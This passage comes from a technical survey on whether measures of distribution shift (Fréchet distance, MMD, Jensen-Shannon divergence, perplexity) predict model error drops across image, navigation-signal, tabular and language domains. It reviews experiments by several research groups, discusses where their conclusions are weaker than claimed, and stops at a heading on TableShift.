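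In that last case the shift multiaccuracy error is 4.9%, the same as if nothing had changed, and the remaining 65.4 points are $\lambda$. Stavropoulos notes that $\lambda$ cannot in general be estimated without deployment labels. Trying to shrink the distance by reweighting the reference data to resemble the deployment inputs may even raise the joint error by an arbitrary amount.

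## Controlled experiments with shifts of known kind and size

In theory, shift distance and error can be closely related or unrelated, depending on the shift and the model. Controlled experiments measure how closely they are related. An experimenter takes labelled data, changes it in a chosen way (such as rotating photographs or deleting part of one class), and runs the model on the result. The experimenter knows the source and size of the shift from having made the change, and can measure its exact effect on error because the original labels still apply. The experiment can be repeated hundreds of times.

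### A strong correlation between distance and accuracy

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, built such a collection for two image classifiers, one trained on MNIST to classify handwritten digits and the other trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, to recognise 12 kinds of object, such as buses and dogs. To make each shifted dataset, they cut the digits or objects out of held-out images, pasted them onto patches of another photograph, and applied three transformations from a set of six that included rotation, translation and changes of brightness. They made 3,000 datasets for digits and 1,600 for objects.

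For each one they computed the Fréchet distance from the training data. It uses the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the embeddings, here taken from the classifier's own second-to-last layer:

$$\mathrm{FD}(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big)$$

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this measure also changes when the data become more spread out around the same mean. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91 for both classifiers, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in distance.

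Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line from distance to accuracy on the built datasets and applied it to five existing ones.

| Dataset | True accuracy | Accuracy predicted from distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% |

The typical error (root mean square) was 9.9 percentage points for digits and 8.6 for objects. The line ranked the two digit datasets correctly but reversed the order of the three object datasets. Caltech was the farthest from the training data, so the line predicted the lowest accuracy for it, but its accuracy was the highest. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's photographs show a prominent object on a simple background, which makes them unlike COCO but easy to classify. Three datasets are too few to estimate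 a correlation, but they show that the −0.91 correlation may not hold outside the collection that produced it.

The way the collection was made probably explains much of its strength. All the datasets for one task come from the same images, so class frequencies never change, and most transformations make objects harder to recognise. In terms of the covariance formula, the shifts differ in size but are similarly directed towards the model's mistakes.

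A second predictor, a small neural network, did much better, with typical errors of 1.5 points for digits and 3.0 for objects. It received the mean embedding and a summary of the covariances as well as the distance, so it could learn that some directions of change are harmless. It predicted 89.4% for Caltech. But it needed far more built datasets to learn from than the straight line, which was stable with as few as 50.

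### One shift, thirteen detectors

The effect of a shift also depends on the model. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, simulated interference with satellite-navigation receivers: jamming, two forms of spoofing (counterfeit signals), and multipath (reflected signals). The study tested how well thirteen detectors distinguished each kind from normal reception using some or all of five measurements, such as signal-to-noise ratio. Each detector's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case of interference above a random normal case. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

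The shift made the interference subtler by reducing its strength. The average AUC fell by 0.002 when the interference was at 80% of its original strength, by 0.010 at 60%, by 0.019 at 40% and by 0.064 at 20%. The loss grew with the size of the shift, and most of it occurred between 40% and 20%.

Individual detectors followed this trend much less closely. Over the 52 pairs of detector and interference type, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the loss averaged 0.50 and was positive in 42. In the remaining pairs, the detector already performed close to chance, so its performance could not fall much further. Detectors that combined all five measurements lost 0.013 on average, while one that used only the receiver's automatic gain control lost 0.051, about four times as much. All thirteen detectors received the same data at each strength, so any distance computed on the five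 measurements would have been the same for all of them.

Training by itself made no difference. A trained detector restricted to one measurement lost exactly as much as a fixed rule using the same measurement. Baweja notes that this was inevitable because both rank the cases in the same order.

### Detecting a shift and checking it for harm

Rabanser and colleagues created artificial shifts to measure how much data a two-sample test needs. They altered the test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added noise, combined rotation with translation and zoom, removed images of one class, or mixed these changes, usually in three strengths and on 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Across all the shifts, the best method ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output probabilities and corrected for multiple testing.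 The table gives the share of runs in which this method detected the shift.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotation, translation and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Large rotation, translation and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Only one class left, some images altered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

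With 1,000 images, the tests on output probabilities detected 70% of all the shifts, compared with 54% for the same tests on raw pixels and 51% for a classifier trained to separate the two samples. That classifier did worst with little data, detecting 21% of the shifts at 100 images, compared with 47% for the tests on output probabilities.

These rates measure how easily the tests detect a shift, and a detectable shift can be harmless. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the reference images covered angles from 0° to 175° and the deployment images covered the remaining angles, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

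To separate such cases from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labeling a few deployment points. The engineer takes the classifier trained to separate the samples, picks the deployment points it most confidently assigns to the new data, and has someone label them. If the model gets many of these points wrong, the shift counts as harmful. The researchers report that the check distinguished harmful shifts from benign ones and needed only a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there were images.

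When the lender's applicants shift from long credit histories (A) to none at all (C), group C's share triples, and the most unusual applications come from that group. The model is wrong about 60% of them, and the check correctly reports harm. When applicants shift from A to short histories (B), the check finds an error rate of 2% and correctly reports no harm. But if group C grows only from 5% to 5.5% of applicants, a large enough sample still reveals the shift, and the check again finds an error rate of 60%, although overall error has risen by only 0.3 percentage points. The check measures the model's error rate on the kind of applicant that became more common, but not how much more common that kind became. If the labels in group A reverse, the inputs stay the same, so there are no unusual applications to label.

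### Changed label frequencies and added noise

The clearest way to test whether some kinds of shift do more harm than others is to compare two shifts of equal size. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, using artificial photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The images came from generative models that also give the exact probability of each label for each image. The researchers shifted only the training data, training a classifier on 5,000 altered images and testing it on a balanced set of 2,000 unaltered ones. The results therefore show the harm from training on unrepresentative data. A model trained on clean images and then given noisy ones might react differently.

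Changing the class shares from a third each to 70%, 20% and 10% lowered test accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, from 97.67% to 97.38%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to pixels that range from −1 to 1 lowered accuracy by 0.08 points. The drop was 1.97 points at 0.10 and 20.75 points at 0.15, though accuracy at 0.15 had a standard deviation of 13 points across the three runs.

These losses compare models trained on different data, whereas the error gap compares one model's error on two datasets. On held-out images with the 70/20/10 mix, the model was right 98.8% of the time, so its gap was 1.4 points. The model trained on balanced, clean images had a gap of 0.5 points. With noise of 0.15, accuracy on equally noisy images was still 98.0%, so the gap was 21 points, which the usual validation score would not have shown.

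Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size, because noise ruined accuracy at a divergence comparable to that of the changed class shares. Their own appendix undercuts the comparison. The divergence they report covers only the label frequencies:

$$\mathrm{KL}_y=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\hat\pi_k\log\frac{\hat\pi_k}{1/3}$$

Here $\hat\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data. The 70/20/10 mix has a divergence of 0.29 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Noise does not change the class shares, so even the strongest noise has a divergence of only about 0.0001. The weak fit reported between divergence and accuracy loss ($R^2=0.04$) results largely from this choice of measure.

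Measured on pixels, noise is almost certainly a larger shift than the difference between the 70/20/10 mix and the balanced one. Each image has nearly 200,000 pixel values, enough for a simple statistic to reveal added noise, whereas nobody could guess which mix a single image came from with more than 68% accuracy. Noisy images should be almost perfectly separable from clean ones at noise levels of both 0.05 and 0.15, so a bounded measure such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be near its maximum at both. Yet the losses were 0.08 and 20.75 points. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues report that the signal from their monitor for harmful shifts grows with the harm a shift does, not with its size.

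### Real inactivity or a failed join

As in the clinic example, two shifts can match in every recorded feature and still have different effects. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study a model that predicts which subscribers of a music streaming service will not renew. Its inputs include counts of recent listening, which can fall because people listen less or because a join fails. The join is the step in the data pipeline that matches each user to a log of listening events. When identifiers in the two tables stop matching, the pipeline fills in zero for people who are listening as much as ever.

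In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20% of users have zero activity. Of those users, 60% leave, compared with 5% of active users. The model predicts that all users with zero activity will leave and all others will stay.

| Situation | Recorded with zero activity | Share of these who leave | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| More users stop listening | 60% | 60% | 26% |
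| Join fails for half of all users | 60% | 23% | 48% |

The last two rows have identical inputs, so every distance between inputs is also the same for both. If more users stop listening, the change is a covariate shift. If the join fails, a recorded zero means something different, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes for the recorded features even though users behave as before.

Importance weighting gives 26% in both situations because it treats each new zero as a truly inactive person. Optimal transport, the method behind the Wasserstein distance, pairs each new record with a nearby reference record, minimizing the total distance between pairs, and gives the new record the reference record's label. This treats the new zeros as active people whose data went missing, and it gives 48% in both situations.

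Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real subscriber data. They simulated a change in behaviour by drawing more of the less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the average absolute error in estimating the model's F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of leavers the model finds.

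| Shift | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both together | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate for the source of shift it assumes, but for the other source and for the mixture, it does worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

Leest and colleagues propose collecting information about the pipeline as well as the data. Many data systems can record whether a join succeeded for each row. An engineer can use that record to reproduce the failure on labelled reference data, by blanking the same features at the same rate, and then reweight the reference users on the features that the failure did not touch. The researchers tested this combined method on twelve public tabular datasets with simulated missing values. Its average error in estimating F1 was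 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 12.2 for optimal transport and 4.8 for assuming no change. It was usually the best method, but on loan defaults from Lending Club, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error, 2.9 points against 3.4.

The size of a fault also predicted poorly how much it harmed the model's performance. In a simulated twelve-week deployment with five faults, a join to the user-profile table failed for a large share of rows in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 12, replacing an increasingly stale record of listening activity with a fresh one would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the users who actually left, and this would have outweighed the gain in precision.

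### Adversarial perturbation

An adversary can search for the smallest change that does the most damage. The fast gradient sign method, which Rabanser and colleagues included among their shifts, changes an image $x$ with label $y$ to

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which grows as its prediction gets worse, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how each pixel affects the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

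If each pixel value changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises, to first order, by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. The first change can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the second for an image with $n$ pixel values, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. Random noise of exactly the same size can therefore have about a fiftieth of the effect.

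This does not contradict the guarantee that a tiny total variation distance keeps the error gap small under covariate shift. If every image changes slightly, the new dataset may have no image in common with the old one. The total variation distance can then be 1, its maximum, even though the Wasserstein distance on pixels is close to zero, so a small Wasserstein distance is not enough for the guarantee to apply.

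How often the tests detect the attack depends on the representation they use. With 1,000 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected it in 83% of runs using tests on the classifier's output probabilities, but in only 40% using an MMD test on images compressed by an untrained network. The difference is probably because the attack works by changing the classifier's outputs. They do not offer their tests as a defence against an attacker, who could look for changes that disappear in the test's representation.

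Selecting which images to include can lower accuracy similarly, even when the images themselves are unaltered. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a strong classifier had got wrong, which amounts to sampling from a mistake region. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reports that, averaged over a range of classifiers, accuracy was 87 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ordinary ImageNet images, and 33 points lower on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

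### From built shifts to natural ones

Guillory and colleagues also tested whether a conversion from distance to error fitted on artificial shifts holds on natural data. They fitted regressions on artificial corruptions of ImageNet, using the Fréchet distance, MMD and a classifier trained to separate the samples. Most of their predictors remained useful for kinds of corruption they had held out. On natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, the distances did not reliably predict accuracy. Using the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate, without a regression, worked better. The natural shifts also included a rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which accuracy changed substantially even though its collectors had tried to copy the original procedure.

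The contrast between artificial and natural shifts extends to other label-free methods, with exceptions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ten of them, most based on the model's outputs, to rank many models by their accuracy on each of 29 shifted datasets. Nine of the ten reached a rank correlation above 0.7 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but none did on two sets of wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The exceptions include a corrupted version of TinyImageNet, where only two methods passed 0.7, and NICO++, a natural shift where nine did. In NICO++, the same objects appear against different natural backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that it is easier because its shift is mostly a covariate shift, with little change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

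Constructed image shifts usually resemble NICO++ in this respect, because the altered images keep their original labels. They rarely include real-world changes that alter the correct label for the same input. In Leest and colleagues' streaming example, the sharpest fall in performance came in week 8 and was already present before they injected any faults. The share of users who left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and the combined method did not detect the fall.

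A simulation can even be wrong about whether stronger or weaker interference makes detectors fail. In Baweja's simulated data, detectors failed as interference grew weaker. Baweja then tested four detectors on real recordings of a spoofer at several power levels. In the session with the widest range of power, their AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.67 at the lowest power and below 0.5 at the highest, because a strong counterfeit signal looks healthier to a receiver than the genuine one.

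## Correlation studies across many language domains

Text offers many natural distribution shifts because the same task recurs in many kinds of writing. A researcher takes several labelled domains, such as reviews of books, cameras and baby products, trains a model on one, and tests it on held-out text from that domain and from each of the others. Repeating this for each of $n$ domains gives $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. The researcher then correlates the distance between the two bodies of text in each pair with the drop in score.

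### Early results on tagging and sentiment

Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, found a very close fit between domain similarity and accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They divided books and periodicals from the British National Corpus into nine subject areas, such as commerce, applied science and leisure, and ran three taggers on all 72 ordered pairs of training and test areas. The best of their six measures was the Rényi divergence between word frequencies, whose linear correlation with accuracy in the test area was 0.91 to 0.93 in magnitude. For the most accurate tagger, a line fitted to the other pairs usually predicted a pair's accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy differed by 4.9 points between the best and worst pairs.

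The fit may have been so good because unknown words affect both the divergence and tagging errors. The simplest of the three taggers gives each known word its most frequent tag in training and every unknown word the same default tag, so unknown words probably make up much of its mistake region. The Rényi divergence, in the form used here, also responds strongly to unknown words. If 5% of the words in the new text never occur in the training text, they alone bring the divergence to at least 7.3, whereas the two closest areas in the study had a divergence of 6.3.

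The labels also contributed to the linear relationship. Automatic taggers labeled the whole corpus, applying the same rules in all nine areas, which limited conditional shift. Van Asch and Daelemans warn that the relationship may not hold for more complicated tasks, and that it disappears for algorithms whose output depends less directly on the training text.

In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) tried the harder task of predicting the size of the drop. For sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is positive or negative), they used 23 domains of product, restaurant and film reviews, which gave 506 shifts. For tagging, they used eight domains, which gave 56 shifts. For each trained model, they fitted a line relating distance to drop on some of the domains, then used it to predict the drop on another. The table gives the average absolute error of these predictions in percentage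 points.

| Predictor | Sentiment | Tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average drop | 5.2 | 1.06 |
| Proxy A-distance on the text | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Proxy A-distance on the model's own embeddings | 2.2 | 0.89 |

On sentiment, the distance on embeddings more than halved the error compared with the guess and cut the largest error from 12.8 points to 4.6. On tagging, where the drops were small, it improved on the guess by less than 0.2 points, and the distance on the text did worse than the guess. Elsahar and Gallé write that all six of their measures beat the guess, but three of them did not on tagging. The relation between distance and drop also varied with the training domain, so a line fitted for one model may be wrong for another.

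They then made the domains easy to tell apart by adding a tag to the start of every review, one for the training domain and another for the new one. The tags were unrelated to whether a review was positive. The distance on the text rose to its maximum for every pair and predicted the drop no better than the average did. The distance on embeddings did slightly worse, although the tags hurt it less when the sentiment model had more layers, perhaps because the later layers had discarded the tag. Ordinary text contains similar markers, such as a "To:" line at the top of a message, which identifies the message's source but is irrelevant to most tasks.

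### Twelve measures on three tasks

Kashyap and colleagues compared many more measures. They took DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further for each task. They used eight domains for tagging, eight for named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and five for sentiment. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the drop in score.

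| Measure | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
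| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, energy kernel | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| MMD, Laplacian kernel | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| CORAL (difference in covariances) | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Vocabulary overlap measures similarity, so its negative correlation with the drop is expected. Almost every measure correlated with the drop to some degree, and simple word counts did about as well as neural network embeddings. But no measure was best on all three tasks, and for named entities, changing only the kernel moved MMD's correlation from 0.22 to 0.50. A team that picks a measure in advance therefore cannot count on getting the highest correlation reported for its task. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the best measure for each task accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in drops on tagging and named entities, and about half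 on sentiment.

The sentiment figures also depend on one unusual domain. Four of the five domains are product reviews and the other is film reviews. Models lost between 13 and 19 points when moved from products to films, and no more than 9 in any other move. With only 20 ordered pairs, a measure could have a high correlation largely because it places films far from the other domains.

The published tagging scores also probably contain a copying error. The row for a model trained on weblogs repeats the row for a model trained on question-and-answer pages almost exactly. If the same error entered the calculation, seven of the 56 drops are wrong.

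Another source of noise is that a dataset may contain more than one domain. Kashyap and colleagues tested whether texts were closer to others from their own dataset than to those from a neighbouring one, and found that the datasets overlapped heavily on most measures. Similarly, Van Asch and Daelemans found a divergence of 6.0 between two parts of the leisure area, nearly as much as the 6.3 between their two closest areas.

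### Source drop, target drop and domain difficulty

A model's score can fall in a new domain because what it learned doesn't suit that domain, or because the domain is harder for any model. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) separates these causes by training a second model on the new domain.

Suppose a sentiment model trained on kitchen reviews scores 92 on kitchen reviews and 78 on film reviews. The source drop is $92-78=14$ points. This is the error gap of the earlier sections, measured in score. A model trained on film reviews scores only 82 on film reviews, perhaps because critics use more irony. The target drop is the distance from that level, $82-78=4$. The remaining 10 points are the in-domain difference, $92-82$, which measures how much harder films are than kitchenware. In general,

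$$\text{source drop}=\text{in-domain difference}+\text{target drop}$$

Now reverse the move, and suppose that the film model scores 88 on kitchen reviews.

| Move | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to films | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Films to kitchen | −6 | −10 | 4 |

A symmetric distance such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both rows, so any formula that converts it to a source drop must give the same drop for both. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 4 points, which is 10 points too low for one move and 10 too high for the other.

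The data from Kashyap and colleagues include a more extreme case. A model trained to find names in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories, had an F1 score of 0.90 on news and 0.37 on WNUT, a set of tweets with rare and newly coined names. A model trained on the tweets scored 0.50 on tweets and 0.66 on news. The distance between the two datasets is the same in both directions, but F1 fell by 53 points in one and rose by 16 in the other. Even the single prediction with the smallest worst-case error, midway between those changes, is off by more than 34 points in each direction.

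Over a whole collection of domains, this puts a ceiling on the correlation. Reversing a pair changes the sign of the in-domain difference but leaves a symmetric distance $d$ unchanged. When a study includes every pair in both directions, the contributions cancel, and the covariance between $d$ and the in-domain difference is exactly zero. Only the target drop remains, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(d,\text{source drop})=\frac{\sigma(\text{target drop})}{\sigma(\text{source drop})}\;\mathrm{corr}(d,\text{target drop})$$

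where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the pairs. If domains differ greatly in difficulty, source drops vary far more than target drops, the ratio is small, and even a distance that tracked the target drop perfectly would correlate weakly with the error gap. Asymmetric measures escape this argument, but to do better they must reflect difficulty and not just vocabulary. In Kashyap and colleagues' comparison, the asymmetric Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergences were no better than Jensen-Shannon on tagging and named entities, and only trivially better on sentiment.

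### Seven tasks and 21 models

Calderon and colleagues ran more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. The seven tasks together have only 180 ordered pairs of domains, so the total comes from testing many models and training set-ups on the same domains. They calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence from word frequencies, using Kashyap and colleagues' method, then computed rank correlations for each model and averaged them. The table gives the results for fine-tuned models, which were trained further on the source domain. The last column is the ratio from the formula above, calculated from the spreads they report. The ratio is exact only for linear correlations, so it is a rough guide for these rank correlations.

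| Task | Average drop (points) | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Domain difficulty and source drop | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
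| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Aspect-based sentiment analysis means finding the features a reviewer comments on, such as a laptop's battery, and the reviewer's opinion of each. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

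On five of the seven tasks, the divergence was almost useless for ranking error gaps. This is partly because there was a ceiling on the correlation any symmetric distance could reach, which was not much more than 0.2 for question generation. But on question answering the ceiling was 0.56 and the correlation was still zero, so the divergence also failed to track the target drop there.

The correlations with difficulty are high partly because the source drop and the in-domain difference are both calculated from the model's score on its own domain. If the three scores involved were independent and had equal variance, the two quantities would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The correlations of 0.53 and 0.51 for the two sentiment tasks are therefore no evidence that difficulty matters there. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 are well above 0.5. On those tasks, the score in a new domain mostly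 followed the score of a model trained there, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95, and had little to do with the score in the old domain.

A team without labels from the new domain cannot switch from distance to difficulty as its predictor, because measuring difficulty requires those labels. Calderon and colleagues conclude that performance in the new domain may be hard to estimate without them. Distance is more useful for predicting the target drop, which is roughly what a team would gain by collecting labelled data in the new domain and retraining. On sentiment, the correlation between distance and target drop was 0.73. A team might reasonably use distance to decide where to spend its labelling budget, even if it would be a poor predictor of rising error.

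### Why the two studies disagree

Sentiment analysis is the only task the two studies share, and the same divergence had a correlation of 0.71 in one and 0.43 in the other. Kashyap and colleagues do not name the correlation coefficient they used, so a difference in coefficients may explain some of the gap. Chance and the choice of domains could explain much of the rest, because one study covered only five domains and the other six.

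The tasks probably matter more. In tagging, named entity recognition and aspect-based sentiment analysis, the model labels individual words, and an unfamiliar word is often one it has to label. A model trained on restaurant reviews to pick out "service" and "dessert" has had no direct training on "battery". In these tasks, word frequencies therefore give some indication of where the model will make mistakes. Whether one sentence follows from another depends much less on which nouns the sentences contain.

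The choice of datasets may also have made distances look more predictive in the earlier study, by Kashyap and colleagues. Most of Calderon and colleagues' domains are topics within one dataset, with the same annotation rules, equal amounts of training data and matched label frequencies. Kashyap and colleagues combined datasets from separate projects, whose annotators may not have followed the same rules. In their results, the score of a model trained on OntoNotes newswire fell from 0.89 to 0.52 on CoNLL-2003, which is also newswire, but only to 0.76 on OntoNotes telephone conversations. The most likely cause is that the two projects define and mark names differently, which is a conditional shift. Separate projects also tend to differ in vocabulary, so some of the correlation between word distance and performance drop may come from labelling rules that changed along with the words.

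Calderon and colleagues found that matching label frequencies across domains can hide large performance drops. In their main question-answering data, a fifth of the questions in every domain have no answer in the document. When they let that share return to its natural level, between 5% and 40%, the worst source drop for one large model rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points. Its average drop barely changed, from 0.3 to 0.5, because moves to domains with few unanswerable questions offset moves to domains with many. A real deployment is a single move between domains with unmatched label frequencies, so its drop can be far from the average.

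### Distances between prompts

General-purpose language models can do a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Calderon and colleagues treat the domain of those examples as the source. Changing it affected scores much less than changing the training domain of a fine-tuned model. On aspect-based sentiment, GPT-4 scored 51.0 with examples from the right domain and 47.9 with examples from another, whereas the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between divergence and source drop ranged from −0.04 to 0.20, while the correlation for domain difficulty was at least 0.79. To limit costs, the researchers used only three domains per task, so each correlation comes from six shifts with three distinct distances. This is weak evidence about distance, though average drops were mostly below 3 points, which left little for distance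 to predict.

Fine-tuning can bring the dependence back. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual model, to translate English into five South Asian languages. They predicted the model's score, not its drop in score, on spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Predictions based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the fine-tuning and test texts were typically off by about 5.5 points, compared with 13 for predictions based on the amount of training data. Some of the differences in score were large. After fine-tuning on 25,000 sentence pairs of Tamil government text, the model scored 38.2 on government text and 1.3 on the Bible. A distance that only separates matching from mismatched texts would predict most of a difference like this.

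In *DA-Pred*, Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025) predicted changes in the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries across 14 datasets, ranging from chat messages to court cases. A regression on word-based features explained 41% of the variance in the change. With a wider set that added embedding similarity and ratings by another language model, it explained 92%. The typical error fell only from 0.23 to 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so most of the increase in explained variance must come from greater variance in the broader quality score. The wider set also includes the model's scores on the source dataset, which form part of the change to be predicted, so the result is weak evidence of how well distance alone predicts that change.

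For tabular data, *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between an embedding distance and the drop in accuracy across nine tasks. For language models, measuring the shift has so far been easier than connecting it to errors. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds unusually large shifts in prompts over time, between groups of users, and between regions.

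### Perplexity as a substitute for distance

Developers of large language models often do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot measure how far a text is from it. Perplexity seems to be a usable substitute for that distance. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Text that resembles the training data should have a low perplexity, so a high one might warn of errors.

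*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) tests whether perplexity predicts how well models solve logic problems. The researchers built a second version of the problems with the same logical structure but nonsense words, as in "sweeping prandates". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, as expected for unfamiliar text, but it did not reliably predict how well the models did on either version.

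One reason perplexity can miss errors is that it averages over tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of only 1% at one point in a text of 1,000 tokens, and nearly 100% everywhere else. Its log-perplexity is about 0.005, close to the minimum of zero, even if the one bad token is the answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this result, in which a model makes confident mistakes on an input while its log-perplexity there comes arbitrarily close to zero. The perplexity of a model's own output can also be misleading, since fluent text can be false. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), generated texts on scientific topics were not more accurate when their perplexity was lower.

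Most of the better results come from comparing different models on the same text, but a team with one model and a new kind of text needs to compare the same model across different texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models with lower perplexity on short texts consistently do better on short tasks, but that the relation is much weaker for long texts. *DataMan* (2025) reports the greatest mismatch between perplexity and task performance on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from civil service exams, and on MMLU, which covers 57 specialised subjects.

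The way a benchmark scores answers can also create a correlation. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that, in compressed models, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 on HellaSwag and 0.20 on BoolQ. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The scoring picks the continuation the model gives the highest probability, so accuracy and perplexity are calculated from the same probabilities. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, and its scoring uses a single token.

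### Reference data when the training data is secret

When the training data is secret, a team can label its own sample to use as reference data. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers designed to contain a correct one at a chosen rate, and it uses labelled calibration data to decide how large the set should be. To allow for a shift, the paper's method compares embeddings of the calibration prompts and the new prompts, and gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. This is a form of importance weighting, and the raw weights become very uneven when the shift is large.

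A distance from such a sample measures how much the team's new prompts differ from its old ones, but not how unfamiliar they are to the model. If the team wrote its calibration questions about contract law and users start asking about medicine, the distance is large even if the model learned as much about medicine as about law.

Secret training data can also make the reference error misleading. Calderon and colleagues note that a model may do well on a task because its pretraining data included the test examples. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a team's calibration questions and gets 20% of the rest wrong, so its reference error is 12%. On fresh questions of the same kind, its error is 20%, which is 8 points higher even though the distance between the two sets of questions is practically zero.

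## Correlation studies on tables and human populations

A loan application or hospital record describes a person in a few dozen columns, and the outcome often depends on facts missing from those columns. This makes it harder to predict model errors from shift distances on tables than on text, where the words the model has to label also show how unfamiliar the domain is.

### Fifteen tasks in TableShift

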